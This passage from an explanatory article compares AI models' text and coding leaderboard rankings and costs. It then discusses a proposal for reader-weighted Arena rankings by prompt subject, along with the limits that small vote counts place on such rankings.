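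| Model | Place in text | Place in coding | Coding Index | Typical cost per coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1 | 7 | 1,291 | $2.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5 | 5 | 1,315 | $4.71 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8 | 1 | 1,487 | $33.11 |

The text scores come from votes and the coding scores from sessions, so the gaps in points can't be compared between the two. The rankings can be compared, and they suggest that a company choosing a coding agent should give little weight to small leads in text chat. Fable leads in coding, but its typical task took an hour, compared with 17 minutes for Carbon, so part of its lead may come from doing more work on each request.

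The choice of signals also affects the result. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 1,346 points and Fable second with 1,338. A typical task cost $8.38 with Sonnet, about a quarter as much as with Fable. A company that mainly wants the job finished might prefer Sonnet, while one whose staff will often correct the agent might think Fable worth the money.

### Letting readers set the weights

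In April 2026, Jung and colleagues proposed a leaderboard that would let readers make such choices themselves. They had sorted the 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 by the subject of the prompt, using 8 broad subjects, 53 narrower ones and 400 small groups of similar prompts. Software development and AI accounted for about 30% of the prompts, so the overall ranking depends heavily on what programmers and AI enthusiasts want.

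The researchers built an interactive display in which readers pick the kinds of prompt that matter to them, decide how much each should count, and watch the ranking change. A publisher might give fiction a weight of 70%, translation 30% and code nothing. With a simple weighted average, a model that wins 60% of its battles on fiction and 50% on translation would then score

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 50% = 57%

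and a rival that owed its high rank to programming would drop. The publisher could also give no weight to greetings and trick questions about strawberries.

Jung and colleagues report that the display helped the ten practitioners who tried it look past the overall ranking and read the results more critically. The study was small and didn't check which models the practitioners went on to choose, so it doesn't show that anyone picked a better one.

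The main difficulty is a shortage of votes. Spread evenly over 53 models and 53 subjects, the 2025 votes provide only about 97 battles for each model in each subject, which gives a margin of error of roughly 70 points. In each of the 400 small groups, a model would have about 13 battles. Even Arena's much larger set of 9.2 million text votes would provide only about 800 battles for each of 427 models in each subject, with a margin of about 24 points. That is almost as wide as the gap between the first and tenth models on the text leaderboard. Combining several subjects reduces the error, so readers with broad needs would get more reliable rankings than those with narrow ones.

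Readers can weight Arena results by type of prompt, but only for the types that people submit to Arena. A hospital that wants a model to summarize patients' notes would have to collect its own examples and have its staff judge the summaries.
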